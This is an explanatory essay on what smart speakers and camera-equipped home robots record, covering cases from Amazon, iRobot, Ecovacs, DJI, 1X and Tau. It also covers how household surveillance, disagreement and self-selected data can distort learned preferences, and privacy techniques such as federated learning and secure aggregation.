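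Google tried to infer more and did worse. It labelled 195 of 200 new, unused accounts as homeowners without children. After the researchers asked their questions, it correctly identified 80% of the personas who rented and 70% of the married ones, but only 30% of the single ones. It never corrected its guesses about income or children. The researchers found no labels for Siri, but their method could only detect profiles that a company discloses. Opting out of personalised advertising worked at both Google and Amazon. Google, unlike Amazon, also let users correct individual labels.

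These labels are very different from the preference models described earlier. "Pet supplies" is a guess about what someone might buy. A robot could not use it to work out whether the dog is allowed on the sofa, or which of two things a resident would choose if they could not have both. Smart speakers have therefore produced a lot of evidence about what happens to recordings, but very little about whether access to a home lets a machine learn what people care about.

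### The end of local processing

For a few years, some Echo owners could keep their voices out of Amazon's cloud by using a setting called Do Not Send Voice Recordings, which made the speaker process commands itself. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025. The company said it was adding generative AI features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

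Amazon switched the remaining users to Don't Save Recordings, under which audio goes to the cloud and Amazon deletes it after processing. This setting disables Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking and personalises the response, so in a shared home the assistant can no longer tell a parent's taste in music from a child's. Voice ID depends on a voiceprint, a numerical description of a voice (and the subject of a lawsuit in Illinois). Tying Voice ID to saved recordings is partly a design choice, because a company could in principle keep the voiceprint and discard the recordings.

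Amazon's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Large language models need more computing power than a cheap speaker has, but they can work from text. Iqbal and colleagues had suggested that a speaker could transcribe commands itself and send only the words, and expected no loss of functionality. That would keep the sound of people's voices at home, along with whatever it reveals about their age or mood. It would not have prevented the advertising profiles, which did not depend on audio. Newer assistants that respond to tone or interruptions may need more than a transcript.

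Amazon reportedly said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers had used the local setting. Jackson notes that the setting was available only in the United States, in English, on three Echo models, and was off unless the owner found it and turned it on. Inferring preferences from behaviour, as described earlier, requires knowing which options a person was choosing between. Most of these customers were not choosing, so the low figure does not show that hardly anyone values privacy at home.

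Suppose that 5% of customers had a suitable device and one in ten of those knew about the setting. The same 0.03% would then be 6% of the people who had a choice. The 5% and one-in-ten figures are invented, but without the real ones, the published figure is weak evidence of people's preferences. It also leaves out everyone who cared enough about privacy not to buy a smart speaker.

Amazon's use of human listeners had been international news in 2019, and the setting was free, yet very few people looked for it. This suggests that most owners did not worry enough to search through menus, which companies can reasonably consider when they decide what to maintain. But the low figure does not show what people would choose if the speaker asked them during setup. It is also partly a result of Amazon's own decisions about which devices offered the setting and what the default was.

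### Home assistants in 2026

The new assistants take in much more than commands. Jackson describes Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on generative AI, as drawing on a user's home cameras, emails and calendars. This is close to the access that Russell said the speakers of 2019 lacked. Amazon opened Alexa+ to all US customers in February 2026. It has a strong commercial reason to make the product work, because its devices business reportedly lost $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, and the advertising profiles did not make up for that loss.

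Google began replacing Google Assistant on its home speakers with Gemini for Home in October 2025. For subscribers with cameras, Gemini can summarise the day's events at home and answer questions about the footage. Apple has been more cautious. It still doesn't share Siri recordings by default on HomePods or iPhones, and its newer devices send demanding AI requests to a private cloud that Apple says its staff cannot see into.

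With these assistants, it is harder to separate recognising speech from learning what users want. An older smart speaker could turn "play something quiet" into text without any information about the household. Choosing the music well requires information about who asked and what they liked before, and it may help to include that a baby has just fallen asleep. More context also improves the choice, so there is no obvious point at which the assistant has enough. For speech recognition alone, a company could at least argue that it needed a recording only until someone had checked the transcript.

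MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI is planning a speaker designed to learn about its users and their surroundings. *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) describes a later leak about a screenless speaker that people can move around the home. It may use cameras, other sensors and personal data to act without waiting for a request. If the leak is accurate, the wake word would no longer mark when the device starts monitoring people, and guests would have no equivalent signal.

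These details come from unnamed sources, who expected OpenAI to unveil the speaker in 2026 and sell it in 2027. OpenAI appears not to have unveiled it by early December. On 30 November, Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Apple Is Trying To Crush Its Hardware Ambitions* (2026) quoted a Financial Times report that still described OpenAI as preparing to launch a range of personal devices. OpenAI has therefore not yet had to explain publicly what the cameras would record, where the footage would go, or whether the company would train on it.

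## What happened when robots with cameras learned from homes?

A smart speaker has to turn sound into words, but a household robot has to recognise a sock on the floor, pick it up and put it somewhere sensible. There is no large collection of examples from which it can learn this. Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, an investor's introduction to a San Francisco robotics startup, contrasts robots with language models, which learned from text on the web. Datasets of robots at work are scarce, and many cover only one environment, one set of objects or a few tasks. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* describes one attempt to fix this, in which 21 institutions combined data from 22 types of robot.

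A robot that has practised in one laboratory kitchen has seen only one kind of tap, so companies want recordings of real work in real places, as well as simulations and chores demonstrated by paid volunteers. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, robotics companies now spend more than $100 million a year buying such data.

### How a remote-controlled robot produces training data

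In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance and sees through its cameras. A company can therefore sell housework before its software can do it, and every job also produces a human example for the software to learn from. Tau Robotics, the startup in Pebblebed's introduction, cleans homes this way.

The operator looks through the robot's cameras and moves its body to vacuum or wipe a counter. Meanwhile the robot records video from its head and wrists, along with the position of its joints, the forces on them and its balance. Engineers match these recordings with the operator's commands and use them to train a model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. In the simplest version of this training, they adjust the model's parameters w to make the following sum as small as possible:

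L(w) = Σ ‖aₜ − f(oₜ, ℓ; w)‖²

oₜ is what the robot sensed at moment t, ℓ is the instruction, such as "clear the counter", and aₜ is the operator's command. The function f gives the movement the model would have made in the same situation. If the operator reached for the mug's handle and the model would have reached for the rim, the difference adds to the sum, and training adjusts the model to reach closer to the handle.

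If a robot stores 30 of these moments a second, a one-hour visit yields 108,000 training examples, each including a picture of somebody's home. Once the model can do part of the job, the operator can supervise and take over when it gets stuck. Those takeovers are especially useful for training because they show what the model cannot yet handle, which will often be whatever is unusual about that home.

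### The Roomba images

iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used human labellers instead of operators. It wanted its vacuums to recognise obstacles such as shoes and pet waste, so it collected pictures from homes and had people mark what was in them. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported where some of the pictures had gone. Test robots had photographed a woman on a toilet and a boy of about eight or nine, and had sent the images to iRobot's servers. iRobot shared them with Scale AI, a data-labelling company in San Francisco. Scale AI's contractors in Venezuela then posted at least 15 images from the project in social media groups.

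Eileen Guo, who investigated the case, explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes that looked very different from Venezuelan ones, and had not set out to violate anyone's privacy. One of them had put a black circle over the woman's face, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. iRobot sent Scale AI more than two million images, according to HotHardware, so we can infer little about how many leaked from the 15 that reached reporters.

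The picture of the woman came with an instruction to labellers not to tag it, because it was included only for context. iRobot could probably have blurred her or left the picture out without making its vacuums much worse.

The people in the pictures were iRobot employees and paid testers, or people who lived with them, rather than ordinary customers. About ten testers contacted the magazine after its first article, and it examined their contracts for *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). In the main agreement, which was roughly 1,300 words long, testers had to accept that iRobot might use their video and images for purposes including "machine learning and object detection". iRobot also encouraged them to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children. None of the agreements the magazine saw mentioned that other people would look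 at the images, although iRobot said that tests involving labelling had their own terms.

Several testers had expected iRobot staff to look at images only when the software failed. One of them, who works in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the filming responsibly but objected that a contractor could export the images. Another received a $30 gift card for letting the vacuum collect data every day for three months.

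iRobot's chief executive at the time, Colin Angle, replied that the company needed such images to train its robots and that the people who collected them had signed consent agreements. The test robots carried a sticker warning that they were recording video. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI, and told the people in the 15 images that their pictures had leaked.

The consent defence is weak because the tester signed for everyone in the home. It does not cover bystanders, the people a home device records who did not buy it or set it up. A visiting child cannot agree to a contract, and a guest would not learn from a sticker on a vacuum cleaner that a stranger in another country may examine the footage.

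iRobot had a better answer about its customers. It said that the Roombas it sold lacked the test robots' recording modifications, and that the model with obstacle detection immediately deleted any image in which it detected a person. That protection depends on how well the robot detects people, and a detector learns to do so from pictures of people. Somebody's privacy may therefore pay for everyone else's.

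iRobot was not known as a careless company. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* notes that Consumer Reports had rated its vacuums best for privacy and security in 2021, and that a security firm hired by Mozilla found no problems with a Roomba in 2022. But an inspection of the vacuum would not have revealed what a labeller in Venezuela could copy from a screen.

### Strangers at the controls

The people who saw the Roomba images had jobs that involved looking at them, but since 2024 outsiders have gained direct control of home robots.

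In October 2024, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that hackers had taken over robot vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several US cities. A lawyer in Minnesota heard his robot shouting racial slurs in front of his family, and another robot chased its owner's dog. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused on other websites. However, security researchers had already shown that people could bypass the PIN meant to protect the camera feed.

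Ecovacs also trained AI on photos, video and audio from customers who had joined its product improvement programme (Techdirt, *Robot Vacuums That Collect Photos, Videos And Audio Of Users*). Two years earlier, the company had told MIT Technology Review that the source of its training data was confidential.

The DJI case in February 2026 exposed more homes, although the person responsible meant no harm. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital credential that identified him as its owner. The servers accepted the same credential for other people's robots, 7,000 of them according to Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who wrote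 about the case for a privacy professionals' association. Azdoufal could look through the robots' cameras and see floor plans of the homes. He reported the problem, and DJI issued fixes.

Encrypting the video on its way to DJI would not have kept him out, because the servers treated him as the owner. This kind of mistake is more dangerous with teleoperated robots because they need a channel that lets someone elsewhere see into the home and move the robot around in it. That channel has to stay available for as long as the robot needs human help.

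### Who owns the maps of people's homes?

Many Roombas build a map of the home so that customers can send them to a particular room. Privacy advocates have worried about these maps since at least 2017, when iRobot considered sharing them with other companies. iRobot later promised on its blog that it "does not – and will not – sell" customers' personal information.

 A company can keep that promise to the letter and still change owners, and the maps then come under the new owner's control.

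Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 for about $1.7 billion, which would have given one company both the floor plans and the Echo recordings. Amazon dropped the deal after the European Union signalled its opposition. WBUR (2025) reported that iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that manufactured most of its vacuums. The sale closed on 23 January 2026.

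iRobot (2026) announced a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to protect US customers' data from the foreign owner. Its independent board consists of US citizens, and it has its own data security officer. Before the sale closed, iRobot's chief executive, Gary Cohen, had told the reporter for TechRadar's *'Your data is not going to leave the US'* that customers' data, including Europeans' data, would stay encrypted on servers in the United States. The servers belong to Amazon.

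The arrangement offers customers more than many bankrupt companies do, but iRobot made no specific commitment about home maps in its announcement. The arrangement also mainly protects against the data reaching China. Customers who mapped their homes in 2018 so that a vacuum could find the kitchen had no say in any of these deals, apart from deleting their data.

### The 1X NEO

NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, has hands that can open a drawer and cameras at head height, while a robot vacuum's camera is at ankle height. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, according to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*.

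NEO relied heavily on people when it launched in October 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that it did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. In what the company calls Expert Mode, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot for complicated chores and sees through its cameras. AI Productivity's *MIT Investigation* reports that 1X's founder acknowledged making no commitment to any particular level of autonomy.

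According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X has promised that owners can use an app to set the hours when an operator may take control and to mark areas, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear on video. The Jerusalem Post reports that no operator can take control without the owner's approval, and that chief executive Bernt Børnich concedes there is always some risk of a security breach.

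These controls are better than anything the Roomba testers had, but they have gaps. A robot in the hallway can see through an open bedroom door. Blurring hides people's faces, but the operator can still see that two people are in the room and what they are doing. The owner approves each session on behalf of everyone at home. A guest would have to know that the robot has an operator before asking to be blurred.

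TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* also reports, citing 1X's published answers to customers, that owners can opt out of having their data used for training. This seems at odds with Børnich's statement to The Wall Street Journal at the launch that people who buy NEO accept a "social contract" on data. He said 1X cannot improve the product without customers' data.

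The two positions are compatible only if most owners don't opt out. If 1X sells 10,000 robots, each owner supplies about one ten-thousandth of the training data but gets an improved robot whether or not they share, so an owner who dislikes sharing has little reason to do it. The default setting may therefore matter more than anything Børnich says about a contract. Owners who opt out of training must still let the operator, a 1X employee, see the room if they want help with a difficult chore.

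It is unclear whether any paying customer has a NEO yet. 1X said that factory production began on 30 April 2026, and in July Mielnik expected the first American homes to receive robots towards the end of the year. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale and still under an operator's control. But customers could place orders a year earlier, so being on sale does not mean that any robots have been delivered. Until deliveries are confirmed, few outsiders can test the privacy controls that 1X has promised.

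### Tau's $30 cleaning service

Tau already sends robots into customers' homes. At the end of July 2026, the company announced the service for selected applicants in San Francisco at $30 an hour. Staff bring the robots by minivan and take them away afterwards. In December the service was still open only to selected applicants and usually sent two robots to each home, according to Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*.

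Song (2026) reported in August, in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, that customers cannot switch off the recording. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) quotes Tau as saying that recording is "why the service is priced the way it is". Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, and its licence to use the footage continues after the account is closed. Tau does not blur faces, and it admits that deleting a video cannot remove what a model has already learned from it.

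The price supports Tau's explanation. If each of the two robots needs its own operator, $30 pays for two hours of work at $15 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. That leaves nothing for the minivan or the robots, which cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Investors may be covering the loss to win customers, as they have for many startups, but the recordings are clearly part of what Tau gets in return.

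Tau sets some limits. It says it uses no facial recognition and does not sell or share the data. The live video goes only to operators in its own facility, and the company that labels its footage can view it but not download it. The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer agrees, and customers can rule out anything else, even a single cabinet. An adult must be at home during the whole visit and can stop it at any time.

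| | Test Roombas | Tau's service | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the household pays or receives | Receives $30 to $120 in gift cards | Pays $30 an hour | Pays $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Who can see inside the home | iRobot and outside labellers | Tau's operators and a labelling company | 1X's operators, when the owner allows it |
| Faces | Visible to labellers | Not blurred | Blurred on request |
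| Off-limits areas | Testers clear away sensitive things | Bedrooms and bathrooms by default, others on request | Wherever the owner chooses |
| Can the household refuse AI training? | No | No | Yes |

Tau is more candid than iRobot was with its testers, and a customer who reads the terms will know that people watch. But Angle's main defence in 2022 was that the leaked images did not come from customers, whereas Tau's training data in 2026 comes from paying customers.

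### Do these recordings teach values or physical skill?

Børnich has argued that robots must live among people to learn human norms. If he is right, privacy limits on home robots could slow their learning of values as well as housework. The data the companies record only partly supports this.

A model trained on teleoperation data learns to copy the operator. The methods described earlier infer someone's preferences from their choices, but here the person choosing is an employee who has probably never met the household. The model can still learn general norms. A good operator doesn't read the letters on the table, handles glasses gently and waits for a child to get out of the way, and a model trained on thousands of visits may learn to do the same. But it may not learn the reasons for this behaviour. If operators never open closed bedroom doors because company policy forbids it, the model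 may also leave the door closed when someone behind it is calling for help.

Tau's microphones are off during visits, so the operator can speak to residents but cannot hear them. If a customer says "careful, that was my grandmother's," the remark does not enter the dataset. The joint positions and forces that Tau records are useful for learning how hard to scrub a pan, but they don't show which pan matters to its owner. The Roomba pictures had even less to do with values, since iRobot used them to teach vacuums to recognize obstacles.

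The clearest evidence of a household's preferences comes from how customers use the controls. A machine could learn from a customer's choice to put a glass cabinet off limits or to stop a visit halfway through. An hour of cleaning might produce 108,000 examples of movement and five or six such choices, and a company could record all of those choices without a camera.

NEO is meant to stay in one home for years, so it could learn more about what people want. It could learn how the same residents react to what it does and where they like things kept. But this personalisation would be useful mainly in that home. 1X needs pooled recordings chiefly so that its robots can grip, carry and clean in unfamiliar homes.

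The need for operators may also be temporary. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that he expects to phase them out around 2028 or 2029. The robots will still need cameras to navigate, and a robot that can clean without help will have more use for information about how each household wants its cleaning done.

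## Does watching a household give an accurate picture of what its members want?

Training a robot on what people do at home assumes that the recordings show how they normally live. But people hide things from a camera, and the households that dislike cameras most never supply any data. A company that intrudes on people's privacy to learn their preferences may therefore still get those preferences wrong.

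### Behaviour on camera

For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) monitored ten volunteer households in Finland for a year. They installed video cameras with microphones and logged the residents' use of computers, smartphones, televisions and store loyalty cards. According to CNN, twelve people took part, most in their twenties and half of them students. Participants filled in a questionnaire every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

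All but one of the twelve changed their behaviour. Some gave up a favourite activity or hid it from the sensors. Others did it away from home, and some went to internet cafés so that the researchers could not log their searches. A robot learning from these homes might have concluded that the residents had lost interest in activities they had only moved elsewhere.

Ten of the twelve participants got used to the camera, and the research institute's press release, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), reports that reactions levelled off after about three months. The researchers attributed this to the participants' new routines, which kept the intrusion tolerable. If they are right, people relaxed because the hiding worked, not because they forgot about the camera, as people often assume. The recordings from month ten would then have the same gaps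 as those from month four. One household never relaxed and left after six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable.

The Finnish experiment's twelve participants were a small and unusual group who had answered an internet advertisement, and other evidence points the other way. *How we browse* (2021) recorded people's web browsing for two weeks. The researchers expected participants to be most aware of the recording at the start, so they compared the first week with the second and found no significant change in activity. Only 2 of 31 participants said they had altered their behaviour. The comparison measured only how much people browsed, so it would miss what they avoided, as well as any change that began on the first day and lasted. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every kind of logging disturbs people as much as the Finnish experiment did.

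Smart speaker owners can protect themselves more easily, because they can unplug the device. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 users in Saudi Arabia using diaries, home maps and imagined situations, followed by interviews. Participants muted the speaker, avoided sensitive subjects near it, or put it in a room where guests would not use it. Some did not trust the mute button and unplugged the speaker instead. One said that his household now turns the assistant off for private conversations. The missing data are therefore not a random sample of home life, because they come disproportionately from conversations about sensitive subjects.

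People also change how they act when others might be watching. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared an account for an AI service such as ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. Some interviewees wrote more politely because others might read their questions, and some moved personal questions to a separate account. One polished the English in practice conversations to make a better impression. They had reason to expect that others would look, since 30 of the 36 admitted reading other people's chats.

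### What a robot infers from a performance

The formula for noisily rational choice shows how such behaviour misleads a machine. Suppose a resident would pour a glass of wine on 60% of evenings when alone. β times the difference in reward is then about 0.4 in favour of the wine. On camera, the resident also cares about how drinking alone looks, which lowers that figure by 1.5 and reduces the probability of pouring a glass to about 25%.

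If a resident usually skips wine because they are embarrassed to drink on camera, a robot that ignores the camera's effect will infer that they usually prefer not to have wine. More evenings of footage will only make it more confident, because the resident is being watched in all of them. The robot also won't detect its mistake, because it correctly predicts what the resident does in front of it. It could check by counting empty bottles, but the resident may have been worried about exactly that kind of monitoring.

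Behaviour that changes under observation can also help a machine learn, as it did when Harriet made a paperclip to teach the robot in the assistance game. A robot designed to interpret her actions as teaching can learn more from what she does when watched than from what she would do unobserved. But Harriet's only audience is a robot that shares her goals, while the people in these studies were mostly thinking of a human audience, such as a relative or a researcher. If a robot interprets behaviour put on for that audience as teaching, it will draw an even stronger conclusion from misleading evidence.

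Domestic workers behave differently when their employer is watching. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, and one said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." Some worried that employers would use a camera's crying alerts to judge how fast they respond to a baby. A robot that watched a nanny in such a home could learn what the employer rewards, which might be useful, but it would learn much less about how the nanny would care for the child without the camera or when she needs a rest.

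It is especially risky to assume that workers who stay silent have got used to being watched. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) compared 30 interviews about smart homes in Jordan from 2022 with 28 from 2025. Domestic workers described less resistance and more adaptation in the later interviews, but an activist told the researchers that "what appears as acceptance is often survival." Many such workers are migrants who cannot change employers without written permission.

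Most of this evidence is self-reported. It strongly suggests that home recordings leave things out, but it doesn't show how large the resulting errors in a preference model would be. Measuring those errors would require a record of how the same people behave when unobserved.

### Whose behaviour is it?

A robot can misread a household of several people even when they behave naturally. Suppose one partner in a couple prefers quiet and postpones the vacuuming 80% of the time, while the other prefers clean floors and postpones it 30% of the time. If each is in charge on half the evenings, the robot will record postponements on 55% of evenings overall. If it assumes that it serves one person, it will infer that this person hardly cares either way, although both partners care a good deal.

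Recommendation systems have had this problem for years. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) notes that most of them assume each account belongs to one person, although families often share a smart TV account. An interviewee in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) found Netflix's suggestions irrelevant because they mixed in a relative's tastes. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) reports that a single profile predicted a shared account's film ratings poorly, and that predictions improved once the system knew who was in the household. The system still could not tell who was watching at a given moment, so the paper suggests giving each member an equal share of the recommendations. That can work for a list of films, but a robot deciding whether to vacuum now has to make one choice for the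 whole household.

The robot therefore needs to know who is present, which takes more data. It might be able to infer this from the day and time. In most of the households studied for *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns* (2012), members rated films at almost entirely different times, so the day of the week was a good clue to who was watching. A robot could use the same method without a camera, but it would have to build a timetable of who is at home when. The method also fails when everyone is in the room, as at dinner. Recognising people by their faces, or by their voices as Amazon's Voice ID does, works better but exposes more personal information.

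Some of the data may come from people who have left the household. One worker told He and colleagues that she had found a previous worker's name still stored in her employer's smart speaker, and she wondered whether it would keep her own habits and routines too. A home robot that keeps a former worker's routines may go on arranging the kitchen to suit that person.

### When members of a household disagree

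A robot that recognises everyone correctly still needs a way to determine whose preferences to follow. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, to help design a robot that respects privacy. One person from each household first drew a floor plan of their home in an online interview. Two to four members of each household then came to a laboratory furnished like a living room, where they met Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen. A researcher in the room controlled the robot remotely and told them so.

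The households marked on their floor plans where they would let a robot go, then discussed imagined situations. In one, a woman dictates her to-do list, including balloons for a surprise party, while a robot with its microphones on rolls past to collect the rubbish. Participants suggested ways to prevent such problems and could ask a Temi robot to act out their suggestions. At the end, they returned to their floor plans and chose the features they wanted most.

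Most participants wanted each user to have a separate profile that other members could not open. They usually proposed that the robot recognise people by voice, face or another physical trait, so they were willing to give the robot more data in order to reveal less to one another. They also wanted physical off switches, limits on when the robot could enter certain rooms, and storage that the manufacturer could not access. Some offered to spend a month or two training the robot, the kind of cooperation that assistance games rely on. Others wanted to do little more than point out objects it should avoid.

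Members of the same household disagreed about which rooms the robot could enter and whether it should keep data for months or years. One mother suggested sending it into her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother then imagined the two of them taking turns switching it on and off. Each command would give the robot a clear correction, but averaging the commands would make the family appear indifferent to monitoring children.

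A few participants said that feeling uncomfortable around the robot helped them watch their own behaviour. A bright recording light protects people by reminding them to be careful, but manufacturers have an incentive to let them forget the robot is there, because the data may then be more natural. One household expected to become so used to a robot that they would no longer notice it capturing financial documents.

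Participants made these predictions after one session of up to two hours, in a room away from their homes. Three quarters of them were White, and 14 of the 15 households included an adult with a degree. The study is better evidence that household members disagree than of how they would settle their disagreements after a year with a robot.

Whoever controls the account may settle disagreements between household members. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) observes that the person who pays for a shared service can often see everyone's data. One account owner told Song and colleagues that paying justified "full control", including the right to delete anything. A worker in He and colleagues' study said that her father was the only administrator of the family's cameras because he saw himself as head of the household. The account owner may also set the robot's limits and answer its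 questions. The robot would then learn the owner's preferences from what they say and everyone else's only from watching them, so it could easily give the owner's views too much weight.

Children are in a weak position to correct an inaccurate picture of what they want. In six of the eight households with children that Li and colleagues studied, participants discussed parental controls, and parents of older children wanted the option to review what their children said to the robot. Parents have good reasons for wanting this, but a child who knows that a parent can review the conversations may stop confiding in the robot. One parent told Song and colleagues that she regretted reading what her child had written to a chatbot after a scolding. Some employers also ask domestic workers to monitor children's conversations with smart speakers, according to He and colleagues.

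An abusive partner can use access to an in-home assistant or robot to control someone. Research on survivors of domestic violence has found that they struggle to detect abuse carried out through smart home devices, partly because they share ownership with the abuser. A frightened person's behaviour is poor evidence of what that person wants. A robot without information about the threat will misjudge what other options the person had. It may infer that someone who is afraid to invite friends prefers to be alone, and then help to keep visitors away.

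### Households that refuse

Pooled data may come only from households that agree to share it. Suppose that 10% of households with a robot let the manufacturer use their recordings, and the company wants to know whether the robot should tidy papers that people leave on a desk. Of the households that share, 70% would like that, compared with only 30% of those that refused, who may be more sensitive about their papers. Across all owners, the share is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 30% = 34%.

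Assume that the company can read each household's preference perfectly. The table shows what it would typically find.

| Households the company studies | Share that want tidying | Margin of error from sampling | Distance from the true 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 volunteers | 70% | ±9 points | 36 points |
| 10,000 volunteers | 70% | ±0.9 points | 36 points |
| All 1 million volunteers | 70% | None | 36 points |
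| 100 owners picked at random, if all take part | 34% | ±9 points | 0 points |

More volunteers make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, because the error depends only on the share of households that refuse and how much they differ from the volunteers. Multiplying the two gives an error of 0.9 × 40 = 36 points. Even with a million volunteers, the company would be wrongly certain that most owners want their papers tidied, and tidying them would annoy about two thirds of owners.

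Statisticians often correct samples of volunteers by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are missing, such as older people or large families. This works if, within each group, volunteers and refusers want the same things. But a household may have refused because its members dislike having others go through their papers. In that case, 70-year-olds who welcome recording would poorly represent those who refused it.

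The size of the problem depends on what is being studied. Households that refuse recording probably want a robot to hold a mug the same way everyone else does, so the data from Tau's cleaning visits may teach physical skills well even though it comes only from customers who accept cameras. Preferences about closed doors, guests or personal belongings are more likely to differ. If the difference were 5 points instead of 40, the error would be only 4.5 points, but none of the household studies described here measured the difference. Albayaydh and colleagues warn that people with strong privacy concerns may avoid smart devices altogether, in which case even a study of device owners would miss them. The Finnish experiment similarly lost the objections of the household that left.

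A household that refuses to share its data can still correct its own robot, but the manufacturer doesn't receive those corrections and may ship the same wrong assumption in the next model. The manufacturer could recruit more households by making sharing the default, though it would have to accept that some of them never really chose to share. It could also ask a random sample of owners about their desks, since people who refuse a camera may still answer a question.

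Better privacy protection might persuade some of the others to take part and give people less reason to hide things. CNN reported that Oulasvirta and colleagues could make surveillance seem less threatening simply by telling participants who was watching and why. That would not reassure someone who is hiding something from a spouse.

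## Can a system learn preferences without its maker seeing the data?

A household that refuses to share its recordings might agree to let the company learn from them without seeing them. Russell relies on secure multiparty computation, which he says lets people benefit from pooling data "without compromising privacy in any way". Engineers also have several other methods, which differ in whom they prevent from seeing the data and in their drawbacks.

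### Processing data on the device

The simplest method is on-device processing, in which the speaker or robot does the computing itself and raw recordings never leave the device. This keeps the recordings from the maker but not from someone with the password. It also limits what the product can do, because the model has to fit on hardware that customers can afford. Amazon cited its cloud's processing power when it ended local processing on Echo speakers.

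Apple runs some AI features on its devices and others on its servers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on a Mac to see which features run locally. The Mac could proofread text and generate images by itself, but it sent text to the cloud to summarise it or turn it into a table. It didn't tell the user which it was doing, and no setting restricted it to local models. An assistant that keeps track of a family's plans would have to summarise text constantly.

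A device that shares nothing learns from only one household. It may soon learn that these residents want quiet after nine, but it can't learn from other homes that people usually knock on a closed door.

### Sending updates instead of recordings

Federated learning trains a shared model while the recordings stay at home. The company sends the current model to many devices, and each device works out how the model should change to fit its own household's data. It sends back only that change, called an update. The server averages the updates, improves the model and sends it out again, often for hundreds of rounds. In the simplest version, each round changes the model's parameters w like this:

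w_new = w_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_c) / c

Here g₁ is the first household's update, c is the number of participating households, and η sets the step size for updating the model. The devices have to do the training, which takes much more computation than answering a request.

Scientific American's *Private Smarts* describes Google's early experiments with this method and says that Google never sees or collects the personal data. That is true of the recordings, but the update carries traces of what they contain. Many language models store a separate row of numbers for each word in their vocabulary, and in some designs training changes only the rows for words that occurred in the data. If the row for "chemotherapy" has changed, somebody in the household probably used the word.

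An attacker can often recover whole sentences from a participant's update. One approach is to guess the text, calculate the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. The attack in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) recovered up to 92.9% of the private training data. It works for a server that can see each participant's update separately, so the obvious defence is to show the server only the sum of the updates.

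### Secure aggregation with three households

Secure aggregation lets a server add up numbers from many devices without seeing any individual number. Suppose three households postponed their robot's vacuuming 5, 2 and 6 times this week, and the company wants to know the total. Each pair of households secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One household adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. The results wrap around at 100, like a two-digit odometer, so 120 becomes 20 and −18 becomes 82.

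| Household | True count | Masks | Number sent to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 (with B), +75 (with C) | 20 |
| B | 2 | −40 (with A), +20 (with C) | 82 |
| C | 6 | −75 (with A), −20 (with B) | 11 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 113, which becomes 13 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the company gets the correct total of 13. It can't learn anything more from the three numbers it received, because any other counts that add up to 13 would have been equally likely to produce them. In federated learning, each device uses this method to mask every number in its update.

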